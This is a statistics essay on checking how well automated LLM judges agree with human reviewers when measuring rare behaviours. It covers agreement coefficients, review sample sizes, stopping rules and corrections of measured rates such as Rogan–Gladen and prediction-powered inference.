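In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied what language models do after a user talks them into a false answer. Two of them first checked 690 test questions for problems. They agreed 77.0% of the time on whether a question had a single unambiguous answer, with an AC1 of 0.74 and a kappa of about −0.04. They disagreed on roughly 159 questions, and the kappa shows that they agreed no more often than if their labels had been unrelated. A reader given only the AC1 would probably conclude that the two understood the task in much the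 same way.

According to *Multi-Label Agreement*, "chance" in these formulas comes from a model of how people would have labelled without the kind of agreement being measured, not from observation. Switching from kappa to AC1 therefore changes the quantity being measured and doesn't correct kappa. AC1 is a defensible measure of how consistently reviewers label a lopsided set overall. It is a poor choice on its own for evaluating a judge of a rare behaviour, because nearly all of the agreement it counts is on the common label.

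Some papers report prevalence-adjusted kappa, which for two categories is twice the percent agreement minus one. It avoids the paradox because it does not account for how often each label occurs. It therefore gives no information beyond percent agreement, and the judge that never flags would score 0.89.

### More labellers and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more labellers. Here p_o is the share of labeller pairs who agree on a response, averaged over all responses, and p_e is found by squaring each category's share of all the labels and adding the squares. In the language check by Yang and colleagues, p_o is 0.99. Four of the 600 labels were negative, so p_e is 0.9933² + 0.0067² = 0.9868, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.24, the value they published. Because the calculation pools everyone's labels, different people can label different responses, as long as each response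 gets the same number of labels.

Software often prints a standard error with Fleiss' kappa. Gwet argues in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the usual formula for this error is invalid for confidence intervals, and he proposes a replacement. Resampling whole responses is another way to estimate the error.

The labellers also have to be independent of one another. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) computes Fleiss' kappa for four sets of decisions about whether papers belonged in a literature review, one from a person and three from runs of the same model. Three of the six pairs therefore compare the model with itself. If the runs always matched one another and the person agreed with them on 70% of papers, the average agreement would be 85%. Adding more runs would raise that average without making the model more accurate.

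Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing labels. It is defined by disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels will differ. In the review sample, the judge and the reviewers disagree on 52 of 400 responses, or 0.13. Of the 800 labels in the pool, 352 are positive, so two random labels differ with probability 0.493, and alpha is about 0.74. If some responses have three labels and others only two, the calculation uses whichever pairs exist, and it drops responses with only one label.

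When two labellers each give every response a yes-or-no label, alpha is nearly the same as kappa if both say yes at about the same rate. Alpha has the same problem as kappa with rare behaviours.

### Ordered scores

Many judges give a score instead of a yes-or-no label. A person who gives 2 where the judge gives 1 disagrees less than one who gives 0 where the judge gives 2, but ordinary kappa counts both as plain disagreements. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

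weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement × weights) / (expected disagreement × weights), with the products summed over all pairs of scores.

Linear weights are the distance between the two scores, and quadratic weights are its square. Suppose people and a judge each score 100 responses from 0 to 2:

| | Judge: 0 | Judge: 1 | Judge: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| People: 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
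| People: 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The automatic and human labels agree on 80 of 100 responses and are one point apart on the other 20. Ordinary kappa is 0.67. With linear weights, the observed disagreement is 0.20 and the expected disagreement is 0.88, so kappa is 0.77. With quadratic weights, the expected disagreement is 1.44 and kappa is 0.86. All three kappas come from the same labels, so a paper has to name the weights it used.

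Quadratic weights usually give the highest kappa because most disagreements are small. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the raters differed by at most one level on how easy a model is to access, and the quadratic kappa was 0.912. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), in which people checked information extracted from court rulings, reports a lower kappa with quadratic weights (0.85) than with linear weights (0.91) for one count. That suggests a few of the disagreements were large and worth examining.

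AC1 has a weighted version called AC2, and Krippendorff's alpha can also use distances between scores. The choice depends on the data:

| Data | Suitable measures |
|---|---|
| Two labellers, unordered labels | Cohen's kappa; AC1, with the caution above |
| Three or more labellers | Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, AC1 |
| Ordered scores | Weighted kappa for two labellers; Krippendorff's alpha or AC2 for any number |
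| Some labels missing | Krippendorff's alpha, AC1 or AC2 |

### Correlation doesn't validate a cut-off

When labels are scores, evaluators often report a correlation. For Bloom, Anthropic's tool for generating behavioural evaluations, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.86. Correlation measures whether one set of scores tends to rise with the other. A judge's scores can correlate highly with people's and still give a badly wrong behavioural rate, because that rate also depends on how many scores fall above a cut-off.

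In the table of 100 scores, the correlation is 0.89. But if a score of 2 counts as showing the behaviour, people find it in 20 responses and the judge in 30, so the judge overstates the rate by half. A judge that always scored one point higher than people on a ten-point scale would have a correlation of exactly 1, but with a cut-off of 7 it would flag every response that people had given a 6.

A correlation or weighted kappa is useful evidence if the evaluators want to rank responses or compare average scores. If they plan to publish a rate, they should first apply the cut-off to both the automatic and the human scores, then compare the resulting labels.

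### Words like "substantial"

Papers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values at or below zero are "poor", those up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

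Other authors use different cutoffs. *AdversaBench* (2026), a system that searches for prompts on which models fail, calls 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate". The weighted kappa of 0.77 in the invented example is "moderate" on that scale but "substantial" on the first, where it would have reached "almost perfect" if the reviewers had found one miss instead of two. The rating for the judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.98 falls from "almost perfect" to "slight" as the behaviour gets rarer.

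The Landis and Koch terms are even less suitable for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. Vach and Gerke advise against applying them to AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. On this scale, the AC1 of 0.94 for a judge that never flags anything would be "almost perfect".

The required accuracy depends on the claim, so no single threshold can be right for every study. A judge that misses a fifth of the cases may be good enough to show that a behaviour occurs in more than 1% of responses, but may not be good enough to show whether a new model reduced the behaviour's rate from 5.4% to 5.0%.

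### Errors in one direction

Kappa stays the same if the judge and the human reviewers swap labels. So a judge that wrongly flags 100 responses and misses none can have the same kappa as one that misses 100 and wrongly flags none, even though the first overstates the rate and the second understates it.

Two judges can agree on most labels and still report very different rates of full compliance with harmful requests. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for running attacks on models that accept text, images, audio and video. Its judge sorts responses into five levels: full compliance, partial compliance, two kinds of refusal, and no usable response. To choose a judge, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 label the same 190 responses. The two models gave the same level to 83.7% of them. They disagreed 14 times on whether a response was fully compliant, and each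 time GPT-4o labelled it fully compliant and GPT-5.2 did not. As a result, GPT-4o found full compliance in 12.1% of responses and GPT-5.2 in 4.7%.

On that yes-or-no question alone, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o agreed on about 93% of responses and had an AC1 of about 0.91, but one model's rate was more than two and a half times the other's. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.2, partly because it was stricter and partly because GPT-4o was also one of the models being tested.

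They then compared GPT-5.2's labels with human labels on 140 responses, chosen by the label GPT-5.2 had given them: 50 fully compliant, 50 partly compliant and 40 from the other levels. Kappa between GPT-5.2 and the human labels was 0.61 for full compliance against everything else. Two people who labelled the same 50 responses had a kappa of 0.56.

The two kappas do not establish that the judge is at least as reliable as a second person. Wang and colleagues decline to say that either is higher, because the samples differ. The kappa from the smaller sample is also very uncertain. If that sample's labels were split about as in the larger one, a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. When partial compliance also counts as a success, the order reverses, with a kappa of 0.57 between judge and people and 0.69 between people.

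The sample contained far more compliant responses than the full set, so Wang and colleagues also weighted the results by how often the judge used each label. Agreement on full compliance rose to 98% and kappa to 0.67. Precision, which doesn't need weights, stayed at 0.58, since people had confirmed only 29 of the 50 responses that the judge labeled fully compliant. The judge therefore agreed with people on 98% of responses even though 42% of its "fully compliant" labels, the important ones, were wrong.

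The published recall of 0.94 is less reliable because it ignores the sampling weights. Human reviewers found 31 fully compliant responses, and the judge had labeled 29 of them correctly. Each of the two it missed probably represents more responses in the full set than each of the 29 does. The weighted agreement and kappa, together with the precision of 0.58, imply a weighted recall nearer 0.8.

Wang and colleagues also compared their judge with WildGuard, a safety classifier from a different family of models. On 1,175 responses to direct requests, the two agreed 98.3% of the time on full compliance, with a kappa of 0.65. On 290 responses from longer attacks, they agreed only 62.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28. WildGuard counts partial compliance as harmful, which affects agreement much more when attacks produce a lot of partial compliance. When the judge's partial compliance labels were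 also counted as harmful, kappa on the longer attacks rose to 0.53. Part of the disagreement therefore came from different definitions of harm, which can't be identified from an agreement coefficient alone.

Yang and colleagues had the opposite problem. For their main measure, whether a response favours the official narrative, they compared Claude Opus 4.7 with the experts' majority vote on 200 responses. The published error counts and rates give the full comparison:

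| | Experts: favours the narrative | Experts: doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 18 | 3 |
| Judge does not flag | 23 | 156 |

Agreement was 87%, the same as in the invented review sample, and AC1 was about 0.82, but kappa was only about 0.51. The judge's specificity was 98%, but it identified only 18 of the 41 positive responses, a sensitivity of 44%, so Yang and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. With so few positive responses, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 59%. That range doesn't account for possible errors in the reference labels, and pairs of experts agreed on this question only 65% of the time.

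*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports both AC1 and the number of relevant studies each model wrongly excluded. Two models can have similar F1 scores even though one wrongly excludes far more relevant studies.

Evaluators should therefore publish the four counts, along with the sampling weights if they sampled by label, and calculate sensitivity, specificity and precision from them. Readers can calculate any of the coefficients for two labellers from the counts and weights, but they can't tell from a kappa of 0.77 alone how many cases the judge missed.

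## How many responses must be reviewed?

The number of responses to review depends on what the evaluators want to estimate and how precisely. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) studies LLM judges that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. One of its experiments used only 100 pairs per condition, to keep the computation manageable. That gave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which was small enough to separate the observed rates of 53% and 99%. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 90% would require about 680 pairs per condition.

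Nobody knows the observed rates in advance, so the planning has to start from the decision. Suppose a developer will rely on a judge only if it catches at least 85% of real cases, and expects it to catch about 90%. The developer then needs to know the judge's sensitivity to within 5 points. For a share p that someone wants to know to within d either way, the normal approximation gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d².

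Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of reviews. Only responses in the denominator of the share count towards n, which means flagged responses for precision and true cases for sensitivity. This is why the same number of reviews can be plenty for one purpose and far too few for another. With the rates from the invented example:

| Responses reviewed | Margin for a precision of 75%, if all were flagged | Highest miss rate compatible with no finds, if all were unflagged | True cases expected, if drawn at random from the full set |
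|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points | 5.8% | 3 |
| 100 | 8.5 points | 3.0% | 5 |
| 200 | 6 points | 1.5% | 11 |

(The miss rate here is the share of unflagged responses that show the behaviour, and its limit is a one-sided 95% bound.)

### Sensitivity needs true cases

For a sensitivity near 0.90 and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.09/0.0025, or about 138 true cases. If 5.44% of responses show the behaviour, reviewers must read about 2,500 randomly chosen responses to find that many. At a rate of 1%, they would need to read almost 14,000. Tomás-Valiente studied classifiers that social scientists use to find things like hateful tweets, and found that test sets of typical size often give uninformative estimates of performance, particularly when one label is rare.

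The judge in the invented example has an estimated sensitivity of 83%, which takes more cases to measure because a share is harder to estimate precisely the closer it is to one half. A margin of 5 points needs about 220 true cases, or about 4,000 random responses. Sampling by the judge's label reduces this only to about 3,500 responses (200 flagged and 3,300 unflagged), because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the cases the judge missed, which are rare among the unflagged responses.

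Reviewing 200 unflagged responses in the example leaves the judge's sensitivity very uncertain. Reviewers found 2 missed cases, which gives a Wilson interval of about 0.3% to 3.6% for the share of unflagged responses that are missed cases, or between 260 and 3,360 of the 94,000. If the judge's precision is 0.75, it correctly flagged about 4,500 cases, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 57% to 95%. Reviewing more flagged responses would hardly narrow this range.

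### Searching for missed cases

Sometimes evaluators only need to show that misses are uncommon. By the rule of three, reviewers can show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of unflagged responses are missed cases if they read about 300 at random and find none. The same conclusion requires about 470 responses if one is a missed case, and about 630 if two are. Reviewers have to choose the sample size beforehand, because adding responses after a find until the result is good enough lowers the confidence below 95%.

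A sample of 300 can easily fail even if the judge is good. If the true miss rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, reviewers still have a 26% chance of finding at least one miss. Someone who expects a few misses should plan a larger sample that allows for them.

A limit of 1% also sounds stricter than it is. The judge in the example is right at that limit, and its estimated sensitivity is only 83%. To show that sensitivity is at least 90%, the evaluators must show that the miss rate is below about 0.53%, which takes about 560 reviews without a find. For a sensitivity of at least 95%, it takes about 1,190. (These figures treat the precision of 0.75 as known.)

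Lawyers face a similar problem when they check whether software missed documents relevant to a lawsuit. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the documents the software marked as irrelevant. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) found that this test gave inconsistent and improbably high estimates of recall (sensitivity). Small samples alone could produce that pattern. If 1% of unflagged responses in the invented example are missed cases, a sample of 200 contains none about 13% of the time, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 100%. About 14% of the time, it contains four or more, which gives an estimate of 71% or lower.

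Using the judge's scores to choose which responses to review can reduce the number of reviews needed. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged responses scored just below the cut-off and contain 800 of the 940 missed cases. If the evaluators sample these separately from the rest and divide the reviews well between the two groups, they need about 1,100 unflagged reviews instead of 3,300 to measure sensitivity to within 5 points. They still have to review a random sample of the other 89,000, because otherwise they would be assuming that the judge's low scores are right.

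Reviewers can also use keywords or a second judge to look for responses the first judge missed. This is a good way to collect examples and learn what kind of response the first judge overlooks. But the number of misses found this way is only a minimum, because the search can overlook some too.

### Kappa

Cohen's large-sample formula for kappa, which assumes a simple random sample, gives

n = 1.96² × p_o(1 − p_o)/(d² × (1 − p_e)²),

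where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. In a balanced set like the review sample, with p_o = 0.87 and p_e = 0.50, knowing kappa to within 0.10 takes about 175 responses. In the full set, with p_o = 0.976 and p_e = 0.892, it takes about 790. (A more exact variance formula gives about 165 and 750.)

The full set needs more reviewed responses, even though the labels agree more often there, because kappa divides by 1 − p_e, which is only 0.108 for that set. Any error in the observed agreement therefore becomes about nine times larger in kappa. A random sample of 790 responses would also contain only about 43 true cases, leaving the judge's sensitivity uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

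### How many reviews can the judge replace?

If the aim is only to estimate the behavioural rate, the judge's labels can reduce the number of human reviews needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, by Jane Paik Kim of Stanford University, calculates by how much. In her two-stage design, the judge labels all N responses and people review a random n of them. The estimate uses the judge's labels on all N responses, corrected by how people's labels differ from the judge's on the n reviewed responses. Because the evaluators know each response's chance of being selected for review, the estimate stays valid even if the judge predicts people's labels badly, though it becomes less precise.

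Let n* be the number of reviews that a study without a judge would need for the desired power or precision, and R² the squared correlation between people's labels and the predictions from the judge's. Rearranged, Kim's formula is

n = N × (1 − R²)/(N/n* − R²).

Her example has n* = 200 and R² = 0.70. People need to review only 65 responses if the judge labels 2,000, and about 92 if it labels 400. The number of reviews can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), or 60 here, however many responses the judge labels, so extra automatic labels soon stop helping. With a poor judge, they hardly help. For n* = 100 and R² = 0.1, raising the number of automatic labels from 200 to 400 lowers the number of reviews from 95 to 92.

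In the invented example, R² is about 0.60. Estimating the 5.44% rate to within 1 point would take almost 2,000 random reviews without the judge and about 800 with it. Sampling in proportion to the judge's labels reduces the number of reviews by about as much.

The saving shrinks as the behaviour gets rarer, for the same reason that kappa does. A judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.98 has an R² of about 0.27 when 1% of responses show the behaviour, but 0.04 when 0.1% do. At the lower rate, it would save at most 4% of reviews of randomly sampled responses. If R² is below 0.2, Arawjo advises evaluators to drop the judge's labels from the analysis, or to improve the judge and check it again on new data. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to measure the judge's errors with using them to label the test responses directly. The option with the lower variance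 depended on the judge's sensitivity and specificity and on the true rate of the behaviour.

Kim also calculates how much reviewing strata at different rates reduces the number of reviews needed. With 500 responses in each of two strata, R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and n* = 200, the minimum is 33 reviews in the first and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. By her formula, a single rate for both would need about 101. The largest reduction she found was 12.9%, for strata with R² of 0.8 and 0.1. With R² of 0.6 and 0.3, it was just over 2%.

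The paper gives formulas but doesn't test them on real evaluations. It assumes one human rating per response and treats that rating as the truth. Its variance formula is for averages, so it doesn't ensure that a sample will include enough true cases to measure sensitivity. In the invented example, 65 random reviews would contain three or four true cases.

### What stratified sampling saved in practice

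Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues found both large savings and large losses in a study with real labels, *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, presented at the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B rated how relevant documents were to search queries, using three test collections whose documents people had already rated. Two collections came from the TREC Deep Learning tracks of 2019 and 2020, with about 10,000 ratings on a four-level scale. The third was a sample of about 15,000 ratings on a three-level scale from TREC Robust 2004.

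The procedure drew one model rating at a time, looked up the human rating, and recalculated the agreement between them. It stopped when the 95% Wald interval had a margin of error of 0.05 or less. Merlo and colleagues compared simple random sampling with stratified sampling. They defined the strata by the model's rating, sometimes combined with the probability the model assigned to that rating. They repeated each test ten times and averaged the results.

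The saving of up to 85% is for the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's rating and the person's. For Qwen3 on Robust 2004, using six strata reduced the number of reviews from about 824 to 115. With strata based on the rating alone, the reductions ranged from 12% to 76% across all models and collections.

For kappa, stratifying saved at most 20% of reviews on the Deep Learning collections. On Robust 2004, it required more reviews than simple random sampling for every model. The worst case was Mistral, which needed 3,025 reviews with two strata instead of 1,298. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to imbalance, because the models had rated over 85% of the documents irrelevant, which put them all in one stratum. The invented example is even more imbalanced, with 94% of responses unflagged.

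Some estimates were also wrong by more than the stated margin. Qwen3's kappa over the whole Robust 2004 sample was 0.211. Simple random sampling gave 0.217 on average, but the stratified runs gave 0.148 with two strata and 0.130 with three. An evaluator of a rare behaviour therefore shouldn't count on the 85%, especially when estimating kappa.

### A second label or another response?

With money for 400 human labels, evaluators can have one person label each of 400 responses or two people label each of 200. For comparing two systems, most of the evidence favours labelling more responses once each. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that one label per item is best for deciding which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate, if the label budget is large enough and reviewers' mistakes don't favour the worse classifier. They also checked almost five billion combinations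 of values numerically, and one label per item was always best.

With a fixed number of labels, collecting three per item instead of one cuts the number of items to a third, which makes the noise √3, or about 1.73, times larger. If each reviewer is right with probability q, a majority vote of three widens the expected gap between the two classifiers' scores by a factor of only 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5.

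Practical tests mostly favor rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that system rankings were consistently more stable when n documents received one rating each than when half as many received two. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used three datasets of emotion labels, a second vote on an item improved predictions of the panel's labels by less than half as much as the first did. Spreading a fixed budget over more items was better in all 15 comparisons, significantly so in 14.

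The result changes if evaluators want to measure how much people disagree. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons of two models, using distributions fitted to real ratings of toxicity, safety and other qualities. When they measured accuracy against the majority label, collecting one or two labels per item usually kept the total number of labels lowest. Measures that compare the whole distribution of opinions usually did best with more than ten labels per item, and often with over a hundred. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which also relies on simulation, likewise found that the best split between items and labels per item depends on the measure.

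Dorner and Hardt make an exception for estimating a precise error rate, and estimating how often a behaviour occurs needs the same exception. Errors in single labels can cancel out in a comparison of two systems, but they distort a rate. Suppose that 5.44% of responses show a behaviour, and each reviewer recognises every case but also wrongly reports the behaviour in 2% of the other responses. Single labels then overstate the rate by about 1.9 points, however many responses people read. If three reviewers label each response and make mistakes independently, their majority vote overstates the rate by only 0.1 points. With 400 labels in a simple random sample, both methods have a typical error of about 2 points, because the majority vote covers only 133 responses. With 4,000 labels, the typical error is still about 1.9 points for single labels but only 0.6 for majority votes.

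A sensible compromise is to label most responses once and a random part of each stratum twice, to learn how often reviewers disagree. The evaluators can then add more double labels if disagreement is large compared with the rate. They should also divide the work among several people. If one reviewer reads all 400 responses, that person's strictness affects every label, and a larger sample would not reveal it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for such habits increased both the number of labels and the number of raters needed for a significant result. For one measure on a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

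### Pilot rounds

These formulas all need a guess at the answer, which usually comes from a pilot. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels per item in the pilot, to find ambiguities in the task before the main round of single labels. But a small pilot gives only a rough guess. If 50 pilot responses give an R² of 0.70, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.82, assuming the scores roughly follow a bell curve. In Kim's example with 2,000 automatic ratings, the number of reviews needed would then range from 39 to 99.

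A pilot that overestimates R² leads to a study that is too small. If the true R² is 0.50, the 65 reviews planned for 0.70 are equivalent to only about 125 human reviews instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R², or calculating the sample size for a range of plausible values.

Evaluators who use a pilot to improve the judge's instructions need new responses for the final check. Arawjo agrees and recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. That is much too few for a rare behaviour, because at a rate of 5.44%, a random sample of 30 responses has a 19% chance of containing no true cases.

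### When to stop reading

Checking the results during the review and stopping once they look good raises the chance of a false alarm. If two models do not differ and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, the chance that at least one test finds a difference is about 14%. With ten equally spaced tests, it is about 19%.

The search for missed cases has the same problem. Suppose the true miss rate is 1% and reviewers plan to read 300 unflagged responses, allowing no missed cases. If they find one, they continue to 470 responses in total and allow one missed case. If they find more than one, they continue to 630 and allow two. Reviewers who used only one of these rules would have about a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the miss rate is below 1%, but using them in sequence raises that chance to about 9%. A simple fix is to plan all three checks in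 advance and allow each a third of the 5%, but the first check then requires about 410 responses with no missed cases.

Testing successive versions of a judge until one passes also biases the result. Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues describe this bias in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, for classifiers that are repeatedly retrained on more data and tested until their estimated performance reaches a target. They warn that the bias may be unacceptable when a classifier must be certified, for example to a court. Suppose a developer tries five versions of a judge, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, and tests each on 50 new true cases. The chance that at least one version catches 90% or more of its cases is about 22%. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again on responses not used to choose it.

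Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is less risky than stopping when the result is favourable. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends the first approach for evaluations that aim to describe a model instead of testing a specific hypothesis. This approach requires items from a well-defined population in random order, and the paper notes that Inspect, a common evaluation framework, doesn't shuffle items by default. If the first 100 responses all come from one topic, the interval may become narrow before reviewers have seen any other topic.

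Evaluators who stop reviewing once the confidence interval is narrow enough should set a minimum number of reviews and use the Wilson interval. The Wald interval has no width when reviewers have found no misses, so a rule based on it could stop the search almost immediately. If 1% of unflagged responses are misses, 74% of samples of 30 contain none.

Anytime-valid methods let evaluators check the results as often as they like. They calculate a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops such a method for LLM judges. As each response arrives, random selection determines whether a person reviews it, with a limit on the average share reviewed. Evaluators can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, and the 95%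 guarantee still holds.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses anytime-valid tests to decide whether an update has changed a model's accuracy by more than a set tolerance. The number of labels needed depends on how far the true change is from the tolerance, which is unknown beforehand, so a fixed budget may waste labels or run out too early. Anytime-valid tests allow labelling to stop once the result is clear, but they give a wider interval at any given sample size. For a single check with a clear target, fixing the number of reviews in advance is usually simpler and cheaper.

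## How should a measured rate be corrected for the judge's errors?

In the invented example, the judge flags 6% of responses, while the weighted human estimate of the behavioural rate is 5.44%. Researchers have proposed several other corrections for a raw rate. If people have reviewed a random sample of the same responses, most of these methods start from the human count and differ only in how far they adjust it using the judge's flags.

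### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The oldest method takes its name from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. It solves the straight line that connects the two rates, by subtracting the expected false flags from the raw rate and dividing by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one):

behavioural rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / J.

For a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.98, a raw rate of 2.88% becomes 0.0088/0.88, or 1%.

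In the running example, the weighted counts gave a sensitivity of 0.827 and a specificity of 0.984, so J is 0.811 and the corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.984 − 1)/0.811, or 5.44%. This matches the weighted human estimate exactly because the evaluators used the same 6% raw rate to weight the counts behind the error rates and to calculate the corrected rate, so the match doesn't independently confirm that estimate.

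The unweighted sensitivity of 0.987 and specificity of 0.798 lead to nonsense: (0.06 + 0.798 − 1)/0.785, or about −18%.

A negative rate is easy to notice unless the software replaces it with zero, as the Python code that Lee and colleagues published with their version of the method does. Given the unweighted error rates, that code would return a behavioural rate of 0% with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0%. Evaluators should therefore check the result before the software changes it to zero. A result slightly below zero may be due to chance, but −18% means that the error rates don't describe these responses.

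For rare behaviours, the corrected rate depends mostly on the judge's specificity. In the example, an error of one percentage point in specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.2 points, while the same error in sensitivity moves it by less than 0.1. Dividing by J also magnifies every error, so when J is 0.2, any error in the raw rate becomes five times as large in the corrected rate.

### The uncertainty of the corrected rate

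Three estimates go into the correction, and each adds uncertainty. Write r for the raw rate, b for the corrected rate and N for the number of responses the judge labelled. Let m₁ be the number of reviewed responses that show the behaviour and m₀ the number that don't. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[r(1 − r)/N + (1 − b)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + b² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

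The first term is the uncertainty from the judge's count, and the other terms are the uncertainty from the human review. Running the judge on more responses shrinks only the first term. If the evaluators in the example had reviewed 400 random responses, about 22 of those responses would have shown the behaviour, and the formula would have given a margin of about 1.8 percentage points. The judge's count contributes about 1% of the variance behind that margin.

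The formula doesn't fit the actual review sample, even with the weighted error rates, because it assumes that the judge flags reviewed responses as often as others with the same true label. In the example, the evaluators decided in advance that half of the reviewed responses would be ones the judge had flagged.

To calculate the interval, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect label to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the judge's count. This keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when the judge makes no mistakes in a small sample. They tested it in simulations with a judge of sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70. The judge labelled 1,000 responses, and another 200 had human labels. Across 21 true rates from 0% to 100%, the interval's coverage stayed close to 95%. An interval based on the judge's count alone almost never contained the true rate,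 except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out.

Lee and colleagues underestimate how many human labels are needed in one example. For that judge and a raw rate of 30%, they write that about 200 human labels, split evenly between the two true classes, give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Under their formula, 200 labels give an interval of 13 points, and narrowing it to 10 takes about 360.

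Even the 13-point interval is misleadingly narrow, because the formula cuts off the part below zero. This judge flags 30% of responses when the behaviour never occurs, so a raw rate of 30% gives a corrected rate of zero. Without the cut, the interval would be about 31 points wide. At a raw rate of 50%, the corrected rate is 33% and nothing is cut off, so 200 labels give an interval 21 points wide. Narrowing it to under 10 points takes almost 900 labels.

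Lee and colleagues also calculate how to divide the human labels between responses that show the behaviour and those that don't. For a judge like the one in the example, their rule would put about 70 of 400 labels on true cases, which lowers the margin only from 1.8 to 1.7 points. True cases can only be identified by reading the responses, so finding 70 would mean reading almost 1,300 random ones. The rule is more useful to evaluators who already have a stock of labelled examples.

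### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It takes the raw rate and subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels in the review sample. In the running example, the weighted counts imply that false flags make up 1.5% of all responses and misses 0.94%, so the estimate is 6% − 1.5% + 0.94%, or 5.44% again.

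Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also requires the sampling weights. In the unweighted review sample, the judge flagged 50% of responses and people found the behaviour in 38%, a difference of 12 points. Subtracting those 12 points from the judge's 6% rate across all responses gives −6%, an impossible rate.

A random review sample shows how PPI differs from the other methods. Suppose the evaluators had drawn 400 responses at random from the same 100,000, and 30 of them happened to be flagged instead of the expected 24. Reviewers confirm 22 of the 30 and find the behaviour in 4 of the 370 unflagged responses. People have then found it in 26 of 400, or 6.5%, but the sample contains too many flagged responses, so 6.5% is probably too high. Each method makes an adjustment of the same form:

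estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (raw rate in the full set − raw rate in the sample).

The bracket is 6% − 7.5%, or −1.5 points. The methods differ only in λ:

| Method | λ | Estimate from this sample | Usual margin with 400 random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 6.5% | 2.2 points |
| PPI++, or the weighted human estimate | 0.72 | 5.4% | 1.4 points |
| PPI | 1 | 5.0% | 1.5 points |
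| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J = 1.21 | 4.7% | 1.8 points |

(The margins use the rates from the running example and the normal approximation.)

The best λ is the judge's precision minus the share of unflagged responses that show the behaviour. In the running example this is 0.75 − 0.01, or 0.74. Replacing an unflagged response with a flagged one adds 0.74 of a true case on average, so each extra flag should add that much to the estimate. PPI counts each extra flag as a whole case. Rogan–Gladen counts it as more than one, because J is below 1 for any imperfect judge.

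PPI++, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also published in 2023, estimates the best λ from the data. For yes-or-no labels and a large set of judged responses, it gives the same answer as the weighted human estimate, which is calculated by dividing the sample into flagged and unflagged responses and weighting the two rates by 6% and 94%.

The tuning matters more when a behaviour is rare. At a behavioural rate of 1%, only about 31% of flags from the judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.98 are correct, and the best λ is about 0.31. For the same number of random reviews, PPI's margin is about 44% wider than the margin from human labels alone, and Rogan–Gladen's is about 63% wider, so evaluators of rare behaviours who use either method could do better by ignoring the judge. PPI++'s margin is about 15% narrower than the margin from human labels alone.

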